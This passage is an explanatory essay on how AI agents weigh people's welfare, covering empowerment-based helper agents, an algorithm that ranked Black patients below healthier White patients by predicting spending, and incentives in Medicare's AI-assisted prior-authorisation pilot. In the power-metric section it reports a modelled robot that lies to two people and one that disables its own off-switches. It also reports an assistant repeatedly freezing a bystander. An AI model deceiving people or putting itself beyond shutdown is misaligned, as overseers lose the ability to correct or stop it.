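Bergstrom's test is whether some division of the cost would benefit everyone, whereas these valuations take the tax shares as fixed. If the version that favours the rich cost £596, it would pass Bergstrom's test but fail behind the veil, because the poorest person would pay £119 for a benefit of £100. The veil test is more useful to an agent that cannot change the taxes.

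*Citizen Preferences and BCA* claims that only the veil-of-ignorance valuations consistently identify projects whose winners could compensate the losers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the paper's test guarantees it. The test is whether the sum of everyone's overall utilities rises, and the expected utility of someone with an equal chance of being anyone is that sum divided by the number of people. The formula also gives extra weight to people whom others care about, so Ng's objection to double counting applies to it as well.

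In *The Value of Public Goods in Altruistic Societies*, Beeson (2020) tested valuations of this kind in two laboratory experiments. When participants knew their positions, pure altruism described their choices best, and the way the group shared the cost affected what they would pay. Behind the veil, the way they shared the cost had no effect. Experimenters can assign positions at random after people choose, but a resident answering a town's survey already knows her income and has to imagine that she doesn't.

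### Envy and malice

Concern for others can also be hostile. Suppose Karl wants to build a greenhouse that would be worth $300 to him after he has paid for it. It would not affect his 40 neighbours, but each is envious enough to pay $10 to stop it. An agent that counts envy calculates a net loss of $100 and refuses permission, and with enough hostile neighbours it would refuse Karl almost anything.

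Harsanyi proposed excluding all preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He had already argued that an agent should go by what people would want if they were well informed and reasoned carefully, but a well-informed person can still be spiteful. In his view, our moral duties to others rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can never oblige us to help them hurt another.

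Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between the preferences Harsanyi excluded and the rest. A shopkeeper who wants to win a rival's customers wants something that will harm the rival, but competition is presumably not malice. Excluding every preference that opposes someone else's preferences would go too far, since it would exclude many moral views, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy. They concluded that his exclusions rest on a moral judgement and not on any formal feature of the preferences.

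They also saw a mathematical problem with removing malicious preferences. Harsanyi derives a person's utilities from their whole set of consistent choices among gambles, and what remains after the removal may not be consistent enough to define a utility scale. A more basic difficulty for an agent is that it often cannot observe motives. A neighbour who complains that the greenhouse will block her light may be envious, or the greenhouse may really block her light.

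Ng's distinction does not settle the matter either. If a mother's grief for her child counts because she really suffers, envy that really hurts should count for the same reason. Ng accepts that we may still have to ignore many such feelings because of practical difficulties and bad side effects. Envy seems a good candidate for being ignored, since neighbours who can stop a greenhouse by resenting it have a reason to exaggerate their resentment.

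Asking only for private values avoids having to judge motives, because it leaves out both kindness and spite. Ng reports that Harsanyi had moved towards this position by 1995, when he wanted to exclude all preferences about what other people should have, even altruistic ones. This would also exclude preferences for interfering with others without malice. In an example of Sen's, a man would rather not read a book but wants even more strongly that a woman should not read it. He may sincerely believe that it would harm her, so a rule that excluded only malicious preferences would still count his. Harsanyi's later rule would exclude it, but Ng objects that it would also exclude the mother's grief.

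## An agent that widens other people's choices

Altruism among a group's members affects how much each would pay to benefit the others, but an agent can also be altruistic itself. Korinek and Balwit describe a range from people who care slightly about others to the perfect altruist, who values another person's welfare as much as her own. If a perfect altruist set an AI system's goals, the system would serve everyone else by serving her.

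They warn that a perfect altruist acts on what she believes society wants, so if she is mistaken, or if society later changes its mind, she becomes a dictator. The risk is greatest when no democratic process can correct her. Suppose Cleo weighs Ana's and Ben's utility equally with her own but wrongly believes that they would both rather have the road than the clinic. Her agent builds the road, and giving their utility more weight would only raise the road's score.

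Some researchers have tried to design altruistic agents that don't need to know what people want. For example, if an agent can't tell whether Ana will want to go to the clinic or the market, it can repair the bridge that leads to both.

### Counting reachable states

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques built simple agents of this kind in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021). They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. They rewarded a helper agent for increasing the choice available to another agent, the leader, without telling the helper the leader's goals. More choice will usually help the leader whatever its goal, because money, safety and open doors are useful for most purposes. The researchers cite a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues that supports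 this for most goals, though not all.

They measured choice in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader could be in after n steps. Entropic choice also takes into account how likely each state is:

E = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

This is zero if the leader is certain to end up in one particular state, and highest if all the states are equally likely. Immediate choice applies the same formula to the leader's next move alone, which is much easier to compute. The helper then maximises

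C(now) + γC(next step) + γ²C(the step after) + …

where C is one of the three measures and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later choice counts.

In the first test, a door separated the leader from an apple, and the door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there, although they received no reward for the apple. In the second test, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end. Far-sighted helpers kept out of the way, but some short-sighted ones blocked the passage. They preserved the leader's options by keeping it out of the dead end, where it would have had few moves, but this also kept it from the apple it wanted.

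The researchers also tested an earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment. It opened the door only when it looked three steps ahead, but with that setting it blocked the dead end. None of the three settings they describe succeeded in both tests.

Two larger tests used immediate choice. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper became about as useful as one that received the leader's own reward. In the other, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers, who caught it less often than when the helpers shared its reward. This may be because the choice measure gave feedback at every step, while the shared reward gave feedback only when the leader was caught.

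These results are encouraging, but immediate choice is an odd measure of how well off someone is. Suppose the leader can move in four directions or stay still. If all five moves are equally likely, its immediate choice is 2.3 bits. If it makes one move 90% of the time and divides the rest equally, its immediate choice falls to 0.7 bits. A leader surrounded by apples may score highly, but so may one whose moves are all equally useless. A leader that strongly prefers one move scores close to zero, even if that move gets it exactly what it wants.

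The two larger tests also calculated the helper's reward directly from the leader's policy, which the leader had learned by pursuing its goals. The helper never saw those goals, but its reward contained information about them. Someone helping a stranger would have to estimate the stranger's policy from their behaviour.

### The person nobody told the agent to help

Later work has often used empowerment, which measures how much a person's own actions affect what happens. It subtracts the uncertainty that remains once we know the person's actions:

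empowerment = uncertainty about the future state − uncertainty given the person's actions

A taxi passenger whose driver chooses destinations at random could end up in many places, so her entropic choice is high, but her empowerment is zero because nothing she does affects where she goes. In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues proposed a way to estimate empowerment in larger environments, still without modelling the person's goals.

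Most of this research involved one helper and one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. Their simulated assistant learned to help a user in a small grid of walls and boxes. The bystander shared the grid, but its interests did not affect the assistant's reward. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability and compared the bystander's empowerment with its empowerment when the assistant acted at random. The table shows how often the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment.

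| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring and serving the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Their definition counts any reduction, however small, so rates near 50% could arise even if helping the user were as likely to help the bystander as to harm them. The 96% rate is much harder to explain this way. The assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby, and the researchers suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistant that maximised empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to interfere. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because the user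 never needed to go there.

One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective. Yang and colleagues tried this, weighting the user and bystander equally, in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and the researchers found no authoritative way to decide how much weight each person should get.

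### Power as the goals a person could reach

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a formula for weighing many people's options against one another. They define a goal as an event someone might want, such as being at the clinic on Monday. For each person and every possible goal, a robot estimates the probability p that the person would achieve the goal if they tried. The estimate accounts for other people's behaviour, the robot's plans, and the person's habits and mistakes. The robot forms no belief about which goals the person has.

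With the exponents they used in their simulation, a person's effective number of options is

X = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

Their power is the logarithm of X to base 2, so two certain options give one bit of power. The score for everyone at one moment is

U = −(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + … + 1/Xₙ)^1.1

The robot then adds up the expected scores over time:

total = U(now) + γU(next step) + γ²U(the step after) + …

If Mia can choose between two goals and be sure of reaching either, X is 2. If she can choose among four but has only a 50% chance of reaching whichever she picks, X is 4 × 0.5² = 1. Both situations would score 2 without the squares, so squaring the probabilities gives the robot a reason to make her options reliable.

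Heitzig and Potham derive the shape of the formula from a list of requirements, much as Harsanyi derived a weighted sum.

| Requirement | Feature of the formula |
|---|---|
| Goals that a decision does not affect should not influence it | It adds up over goals |
| Reliable options should count for more | The exponent on each probability is above 1 |
| People whom a decision does not affect should not influence it | It adds up over people |
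| Moving power from someone with more to someone with less is an improvement | Further gains count for less as a person's power grows |
| One person's gain should never justify taking another's last choice between two options | Each person's term is 1/X or steeper |
| The robot should avoid large swings in total power over time | The exponent on the total is above 1 |
| Multiplying every probability by the same factor should not change the robot's decision | It uses powers and not other curves |

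These requirements do not fix the exact exponents, so the designers had to decide how much to favour reliability, equality and stability. They chose 2, 1 and 1.1.

They also don't want the robot to maximise the score completely, in case the formula misses something important about power. Instead, it chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but this leaves a small chance that it will choose a disastrous one.

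In their simulation, a locked door stood between a person and that person's destination. The robot did not know the destination and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The simulation had only one person, so the robot never had to trade one person's power against another's. The evidence about such trade-offs comes instead from examples the researchers worked out mathematically.

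### Taking one person's last choice

Suppose Mia, Noah and Olga each have two options that are certain to succeed. The robot can take away one of Mia's options and give Noah and Olga more. It prefers whichever arrangement has the lowest sum of 1/X over the three people.

| Arrangement | Mia | Noah | Olga | Total of 1/X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.500 |
| Take one from Mia and give Noah 998 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 1.501 |
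| Take one from Mia and give Noah and Olga three each | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.400 |

Noah's gain alone can never outweigh Mia's loss, however large, as the requirement says. But modest gains for Noah and Olga together do outweigh it, so the protection fails as soon as two other people benefit. A steeper formula only increases the number of people needed. With 1/X³ in place of 1/X, eight people who start with two options each could together outweigh Mia's loss, so neither version keeps her last choice safe in a town of thousands.

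The formula gives an extra option four times as much weight when it goes to someone who has half as many options. In the family of utility functions from the clinic and road example, this corresponds to an η of 2, which gives the worse off more priority than the 1.4 in the White House's revised guidance. People may well approve of that priority, but it is an ethical choice, and the robot makes it without knowing what anyone wants.

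Equal concern for power does not guarantee equal resources either. If power rises linearly with resources, the robot divides them equally between two people. In one example, power rises with the square of resources, and the robot gives them all to one person.

### When more options are worse

The options a person has are a proxy for their welfare. Suppose Mia wants to visit her daughter, and the robot can either repair the bus that goes there or open a shop with thirty kinds of tea. If the robot's model treats each tea as a separate goal, the shop adds more to her power than the bus does. If it treats "buy tea" as one goal, the shop loses that advantage, although nothing in Mia's life has changed. Comparisons between people have the same problem, because someone whose options are modelled in finer detail looks more powerful and so gets less priority.

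The designers could give more important goals more weight. Heitzig and Potham consider weighting goals by how plausible they are, but choosing the weights requires a view about what people want, which they hoped to avoid. Philosophers who value freedom have instead proposed lists of fundamental capabilities. A list could put visiting family above choosing tea, but Heitzig and Potham point out that such lists are hard to compile.

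Their formula allows for mistakes, so adding options can make a menu worse. Suppose Olga picks the option she wants 83% of the time from a menu of 5, 53% of the time from a menu of 19 and 17% of the time from a menu of 100. Her effective number of options is 3.5, 5.3 and 2.8 respectively, so the robot offers her about 19. Someone who makes fewer mistakes would get a longer menu. But the formula doesn't account for the possibility that Olga dislikes choosing and would rather have the robot pick for her.

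It also discourages decisions that close off later ones. In one example, the robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. With ordinary values for patience and other options, the robot supplies the pill only if the chance that the person will take it is below about one in a million per time step. Most people would welcome that caution. But by the same arithmetic, the robot values the option of entering a monastery for life mainly for people who will not use it, and it has a reason to obstruct someone who wants to enter, since that also gives up many later options.

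Two other examples raise Korinek and Balwit's warning about dictators again. Suppose Noah and Olga are planning separate projects, and each can insist on their own terms or give way. If one insists and the other gives way, their chances of success are 100% and 33% respectively. If both give way, each has a 75% chance, and if both insist, each has a 17% chance. Someone who expects the other to insist does better by giving way, so the robot can get both to give way by falsely telling each that the other will insist. The robot lies because this lowers the total of 1/X from 10 to about 3.6. An agent maximising the plain sum of their chances would also lie, since 75% and 75% add up to more than 100% and 33%.

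In the other example, one button pauses the robot and another destroys it. The robot usually leaves only the pause button working, but it disables both if it calculates that a person has 100 options with its help and only about one without it. The robot itself estimates how much the person depends on it, and if its estimate is too high, the person can no longer switch it off. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases total human power. But if the robot's estimates are wrong, its actions may reduce people's power when it predicts an increase, so the buttons should stay outside its control.

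### Who would buy an altruistic agent

Even a well-designed altruistic agent needs someone willing to use it. Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2020), in *Norms for Beneficial A.I*, simulated a population whose members could make their own decisions or delegate them to AI systems. The systems' policies ranged from selfish, which serves only the owner, to utilitarian. Whenever two members met, they played a game in which each had four possible actions. The AI systems saw the true payoffs for both sides, while people saw them with random errors.

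Without regulation, purely selfish systems had the strongest advantage, even though utilitarian ones brought significant benefits to their owners and to society. Some intermediate policies benefited adopters without making non-adopters worse off, which raised total wealth and reduced inequality. But people did not adopt these policies on their own, and Fernandes and colleagues conclude that spreading them would require outside regulation.

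Suppose two neighbours' agents take turns making decisions. A selfish agent gains 5 for its owner and leaves the neighbour 4 worse off, while a utilitarian one gains 2 for its owner and 3 for the neighbour. After one turn each, both neighbours have 5 if both agents are utilitarian and 1 if both are selfish. Yet each neighbour gets 3 more by switching from a utilitarian agent to a selfish one, whichever kind the other has.

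The simulation may exaggerate the advantage of selfishness. In its games, each outcome transfers an amount from one side to the other and gives each side a bonus of at most 40% of that amount. One side therefore loses in every outcome, even though the two sides together gain. Real agents can often find arrangements that benefit both sides, and a buyer gives up less by choosing an agent that looks for them.

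The simulation also assumes that every AI system knows exactly what both sides want, so the utilitarian systems cannot make the perfect altruist's mistake. They lose out because individuals choose their own agents. A town council would avoid this competition by buying one agent for all its residents instead of leaving each household to buy its own.

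## A health algorithm that predicted spending instead of illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex health problems. Dedicated nurses keep in touch with these patients, clinics reserve appointments for them, and staff coordinate their care. The programmes aim to stop illnesses from getting worse and to avoid expensive emergency treatment. They cost a lot to run, so hospitals use algorithms to choose who gets a place.

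In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. It predicted each patient's costs for the coming year, and hospitals used the prediction as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. The cost predictions were accurate, but they ranked many Black patients below healthier White patients.

### Equal scores and unequal health

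The algorithm calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, which listed each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs. It did not use race. Its developers chose total medical spending in the following year as the training target, the quantity it learned to predict from past examples. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. For the rest of the top 45%, it asked each patient's doctor to consider the programme.

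The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. They used the hospital's records to measure illness independently of spending. They counted the chronic conditions active in the year the score was meant to predict, and looked at test results for blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia.

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also tested 0.6 percentage points higher for long-term blood sugar, a difference that earlier research associates with a 30% higher death rate.

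To see how this affected who got a place, the researchers simulated removing the gap. They compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if they had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure shows how large the gap was, but a better algorithm might not reach it, because the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded after the algorithm had made its prediction.

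### Need multiplied by access

A simple model explains how accurate predictions can produce this result. Suppose that person i's spending is

sᵢ = nᵢ × aᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of illnesses the person has and aᵢ is what the health system spends on each. The second number is lower for people who have trouble getting care, perhaps because they have no car or cannot take time off work.

Petra and Quinn have the same four illnesses. Petra's care costs $2,000 per illness and Quinn's costs $1,500, so a perfect forecast of spending gives Petra a score of $8,000 and Quinn $6,000. If the programme takes everyone with a score of at least $7,500, Petra qualifies, but Quinn would need a fifth illness to get a place.

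If two people have the same score, then n₁a₁ = n₂a₂, and the one with less access must have more illnesses. A patient with Quinn's access has a third more illnesses than a patient with Petra's access and the same score. At the selection threshold, the hospital's Black patients had 26% more illnesses than its White patients. The formula would produce this gap if spending per illness were about a fifth lower for Black patients.

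Actual spending is not exactly proportional to illness, but the hospital's data show the same pattern. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Black patients' average bill was still higher overall, at $8,442 compared with $7,540 for White patients, because they had more illnesses. Anyone who compared only the average bills could have concluded that Black patients were getting plenty of care.

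Poverty explains some of the difference in access, but relations between patients and doctors probably matter too. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that assigned Black patients to doctors at random. Those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

More accurate predictions of spending can make a model worse at ranking patients by how ill they are. If a model is given only the fact that Petra and Quinn have four illnesses each, its best prediction is $7,000 for both, and it ranks them equally. If it is also given last year's bills, it can predict their spending exactly, at $8,000 for Petra and $6,000 for Quinn, but it then ranks Petra higher even though they are equally ill.

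Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a general version of this. Suppose that, among people who are alike in everything else the model uses, an extra piece of information is associated with a higher value of the proxy but a lower or unchanged value of the outcome that matters. Leaving that information out then improves predictions of the outcome. The result assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with the extra information.

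They also tried this on a synthetic version of the hospital's data, using two models that predicted spending. One used 150 variables, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. It also selected more Black patients.

### Passing a fairness test in dollars

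A common test of fairness is calibration, which requires people with the same score to have the same average outcome whatever their group. The algorithm was roughly calibrated for spending but not for illness. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

Under the formula, no score can pass both the spending and illness versions of the test if spending per illness is fixed within each group but differs between groups. A group's average spending is then its average number of illnesses multiplied by its spending per illness, so two groups with equal average spending must have different average numbers of illnesses. Whoever runs the test has to decide which outcome matters before they can interpret the result.

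*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) tells auditors to write down both the ideal target, which is what the algorithm should predict to inform the decision, and the actual target, which is what it does predict. It calls the harm from a mismatch between them "label choice bias", and points out that no automatic check against the actual target can reveal it. Removing race from the data does not prevent this bias, since a model can learn from other variables who tends to cost less.

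### Three other training targets

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total spending. Another predicted avoidable spending, by which they meant the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

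| Training target | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the model's target from total spending to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group also accounted for about 40% more of the population's illness, so the change improved racial balance without making the model less accurate about illness. The model became worse at finding expensive patients, but it found almost as much avoidable spending as before.

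Doctors could decide whom to enrol, but the researchers found that they did little to correct the commercial algorithm's ranking. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random at each score level, at the same rates as the doctors, would have produced 18.3%. Enrolling those with the most predicted illness at each level would have produced 26.9%.

### The company and the regulators

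The algorithm was part of Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. UnitedHealth told the Star Tribune that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do" (*Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). In a *Nature* report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". It said hospitals should consider many things besides the cost model, most importantly the doctor's expertise. The enrolment figures from the hospital the researchers studied give that defence little support.

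Optum also repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company, unpaid, on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new target reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, with the same kinds of input data and the same training process.

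In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. The regulators called the results "unlawful in New York" whether or not they were intended, Fox 5 NY reported in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The following year, Congress asked a federal research agency to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*.

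### Audits up to 2026

Predicting spending does not always produce a racial gap. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) tested two cost-predicting models sold by their own firm. They used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, to compare 135,247 Black patients with the same number of White patients of similar ages. Among patients whom one model scored in the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 21.5 chronic conditions and White patients had 21.7. The difference was even smaller for the other model.

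Rode and Leida suggest that their models avoided the problem because they did not use past costs and made little use of past procedures, which fits what Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found. But another explanation follows from the formula. In the age-matched Medicare sample, Black patients cost $978 a month and had 9.4 recorded conditions, while White patients cost $915 and had 9.3. Spending per recorded condition was therefore no lower for Black patients, so there is no obvious reason why a model trained to predict spending would rank them too low.

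This result is reassuring only if the records are complete. The conditions came from insurance claims, and Rode and Leida acknowledge that the test therefore could not count illnesses that no doctor had diagnosed. If undiagnosed illness was more common among Black patients, their spending per actual illness may have been lower after all.

Later work has made the problem easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified spending as the more biased target from a sample of only 1,024 patients. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) compares two models that differed only in whether they learned to predict spending or chronic conditions. The choice of target made a difference of 0.47 conditions, in a population that averaged 1.35. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define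 it* points out that regulators can run such tests with only an algorithm's scores and data on the outcome that matters, without seeing inside the algorithm.

It is less clear how many hospitals have changed their targets. In 2020, Rode and Leida wrote that most risk-scoring algorithms were designed to predict costs. A summary by the Better Care Playbook describes insurers choosing patients by their predicted risk of chronic disease, hospital admission or failing to take medicine, so some insurers use other targets. But audits of particular models cannot show how common spending targets still are, and *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) still warned against using predicted spending alone to decide who would benefit from care.

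### The case for predicting spending

Spending has advantages as a target. Insurers already record it for everyone they cover, and it combines many kinds of illness into one number. It also partly reflects how serious each illness is, whereas a count of chronic conditions gives mild arthritis the same weight as heart failure.

Counts of recorded illnesses also depend on access to care. Suppose Quinn has four illnesses but doctors have diagnosed only three. A model that perfectly predicts recorded illnesses gives Petra 4 and Quinn 3, the same ratio as their spending, so changing the target makes no difference. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* acknowledges this weakness in diagnoses and recommends comparing several measures, including laboratory results, though these too exist only for people who come in for a test.

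Spending is the right target for some purposes. An insurer setting aside money for next year's claims needs to know that Quinn will probably cost $6,000, and adjusting that figure for poor access to care would make its budget wrong. Care programmes also exist partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues call future costs a reasonable target for that reason.

But total spending is a poor target even for a programme meant only to save money. Such programmes save money by preventing emergencies, and they tend to increase spending on ordinary appointments and help at home. Suppose a place in the programme prevents a tenth of a patient's avoidable spending. For every $1 million of avoidable spending in the population, selecting the top 3% by predicted avoidable spending would save $21,500. Selecting by total spending would save $18,700, and by chronic conditions $18,200. The hospital could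 save more money and select more Black patients by predicting avoidable spending instead of total spending.

None of these targets measures how much the programme would help someone. The liver score compares survival with and without a transplant, but the care algorithm is based on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Rode and Leida note that a high score may come from one very expensive condition, such as haemophilia, and that treatment may already be keeping a patient's illnesses under control. A less ill patient with unmanaged diabetes could gain more from a nurse's calls.

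*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an early abstract of the study, traces the bias to the algorithm's objective function and to the different aims of health companies and society. If a hospital wants to help its sickest patients, predicting spending measures the wrong thing, and the hospital has its own reasons to fix that. If it cares only about its budget, switching to predicting avoidable spending may help Black patients as a side effect, but the hospital has no reason to look for illness that costs it little. Getting it to do so would take a regulator or an insurer willing to change the hospital's goal.

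## Medicare reviewers paid from the spending they avoid

Since January 2026, six technology companies in an American programme have used AI to help decide whether traditional Medicare will pay for certain treatments. The hospitals' algorithm only predicted spending, but these companies earn a share of what Medicare would have spent on the treatments they refuse.

Traditional Medicare, the part of the insurance programme that the federal government runs itself, has rarely required approval before a doctor treats someone. Private insurers widely use this requirement, known as prior authorisation. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), introduces it for 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections into the spine for pain, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma,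 Texas and Washington, with one company reviewing requests in each state. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to continue the pilot until the end of 2031.

### From a request to a decision

Suppose Rosa's doctor wants to treat her back pain with one of the 13 services. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The doctor sends a request and Rosa's medical records to the company, either directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare's bills.
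2. The company checks that the request is complete and that the pilot covers both Rosa and the treatment. If not, it dismisses the request without considering whether she needs the treatment.
3. The company's software and clinical staff compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules, which the pilot does not change.
4. If the request meets the rules, the company approves it for 120 days.
5. If the request does not seem to meet them, one of the company's clinicians must review it and confirm this before the company can refuse.
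6. The company normally sends its decision within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger Rosa's life or health.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. She can appeal formally only after she has treated Rosa, billed Medicare and had the claim rejected, so she cannot appeal if Rosa goes without the treatment.

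The doctor can also skip the request and treat Rosa immediately. The regional contractor then holds the bill while the company asks for the records, which the doctor has 45 days to send. If the company decides the treatment didn't meet the rules, Medicare doesn't pay.

A clinician has to confirm refusals but not approvals, which suits software meant to approve easy cases quickly. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports critics' concern that this doesn't protect patients enough because busy clinicians often defer to the software's recommendation. The clinicians also work for a company that earns money only from refusals.

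### What a refusal earns

For each refusal that stands, CMS pays the company

payment = 0.25 × b × (1 − d) × q

The benchmark price b is the average amount Medicare paid over the previous year for a visit that included the treatment. CMS adjusts it to current rates and leaves out the patient's share of the bill. The discount d is the proportion of bills for the treatment that Medicare rejected as medically unnecessary in 2025. It stops the company from earning money for savings that Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier q is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's scores for matters such as accuracy and speed.

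Published accounts differ on the company's share. In March 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot, put it at up to 20%. Later reports put it at up to 25%, which matches the rate in CMS's guide before the discount and quality multiplier reduce it.

A refusal stands unless the company approves a new request sent within 120 days or somebody wins an appeal. If an appeal succeeds after CMS has paid the company, CMS takes the money back. The company earns nothing for approving a request, although it has to pay for the review.

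Let s be the chance that a refusal stands, and let k be the expected cost of refusing, including the clinician's time, later reviews and any penalties. The company's expected gain from refusing a request instead of approving it is then

G = 0.25 × b × (1 − d) × q × s − k

A company that cared only about its profit from the pilot would refuse every request with a positive G, provided its clinicians agreed. Like the dollar total for the turbine rule, the formula has no term for health. Rosa's need for treatment affects the company's profit only if it raises the cost of refusing her request or the chance that the refusal is overturned.

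CMS has a broader aim. CMS's *Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites the law behind the pilot, which authorises tests that reduce spending while preserving or improving the quality of care. The company's payment depends mostly on reducing spending.

### When a wrongful refusal pays

Suppose the benchmark price is $4,000, the discount is 10% and the company has the highest quality multiplier. The company earns 0.25 × $4,000 × 0.9 = $900 for each refusal that stands. Rosa's doctor requests a treatment that meets Medicare's rules and would relieve her pain. Sam's doctor requests the same treatment, but it would do nothing for him. If the company refuses both requests and neither doctor challenges the refusal, it earns $900 for each patient.

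| Refusal | Payment if it stands | Chance it stands | Cost of refusing | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | $900 | 95% | $50 | $805 |
| Rosa, if her doctor rarely challenges refusals | $900 | 95% | $50 | $805 |
| Rosa, if her doctor often challenges them | $900 | 40% | $110 | $250 |
| Rosa, if she also needs a cheaper treatment ($400) | $90 | 40% | $110 | −$74 |

The company earns as much from a wrongful refusal as from a rightful one if both cost it the same and are equally likely to stand. Frequent challenges make refusing Rosa less profitable than refusing Sam, but still more profitable than approving her treatment. If refusing her costs the company $110, the refusal stops being profitable only when its chance of standing falls below about 12%. For that to happen, doctors would have to get about seven in eight wrongful refusals overturned.

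The last row shows that the incentive is weaker for cheap treatments. CMS has good reason to want companies to look hardest at expensive waste, but the same formula makes it most profitable to refuse expensive treatments that patients need.

Averted spending also differs from what Medicare saves. Suppose Rosa gives up on the $4,000 treatment and has another that costs Medicare $3,000. Medicare saves $1,000 and pays the company $900 of it. If her doctor instead waits more than 120 days before asking again, and the company then approves the request, Medicare pays for the treatment after all, but under the guide's rules the company can still earn $900 for the first refusal.

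CMS pays the company only for refusals. If Sam's doctor knows a clinician will check the request, he may never send it. Medicare then saves the full $4,000, but the company earns nothing because it had no request to refuse.

### How far the penalties go

EFF objects that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% or 10%, but the penalty is more effective than it sounds because it applies to all of a company's refusals in that quarter. Suppose a company makes 1,000 refusals like Sam's, for an expected gain of $805,000. Refusing 100 patients like Rosa, whose doctors often challenge refusals, would add $25,000. But if those errors lowered the multiplier from 100% to 90%, the company would be about $64,000 worse off than if it had approved their treatment.

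But the penalty stops growing at 10%. At about 400 wrongful refusals, the company recovers what it lost, and each additional refusal adds to its profit. The multiplier can therefore deter a company from making a few hundred errors but not from making a thousand.

CMS also has stronger penalties. According to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the agency regularly audits decisions and can withhold payments, demand a plan for correcting faults or remove a company from the pilot. The threat of losing several years of income could outweigh everything in the table. But it works only if the agency finds the wrongful refusals, and when a patient gives up, no appeal draws the agency's attention to the refusal.

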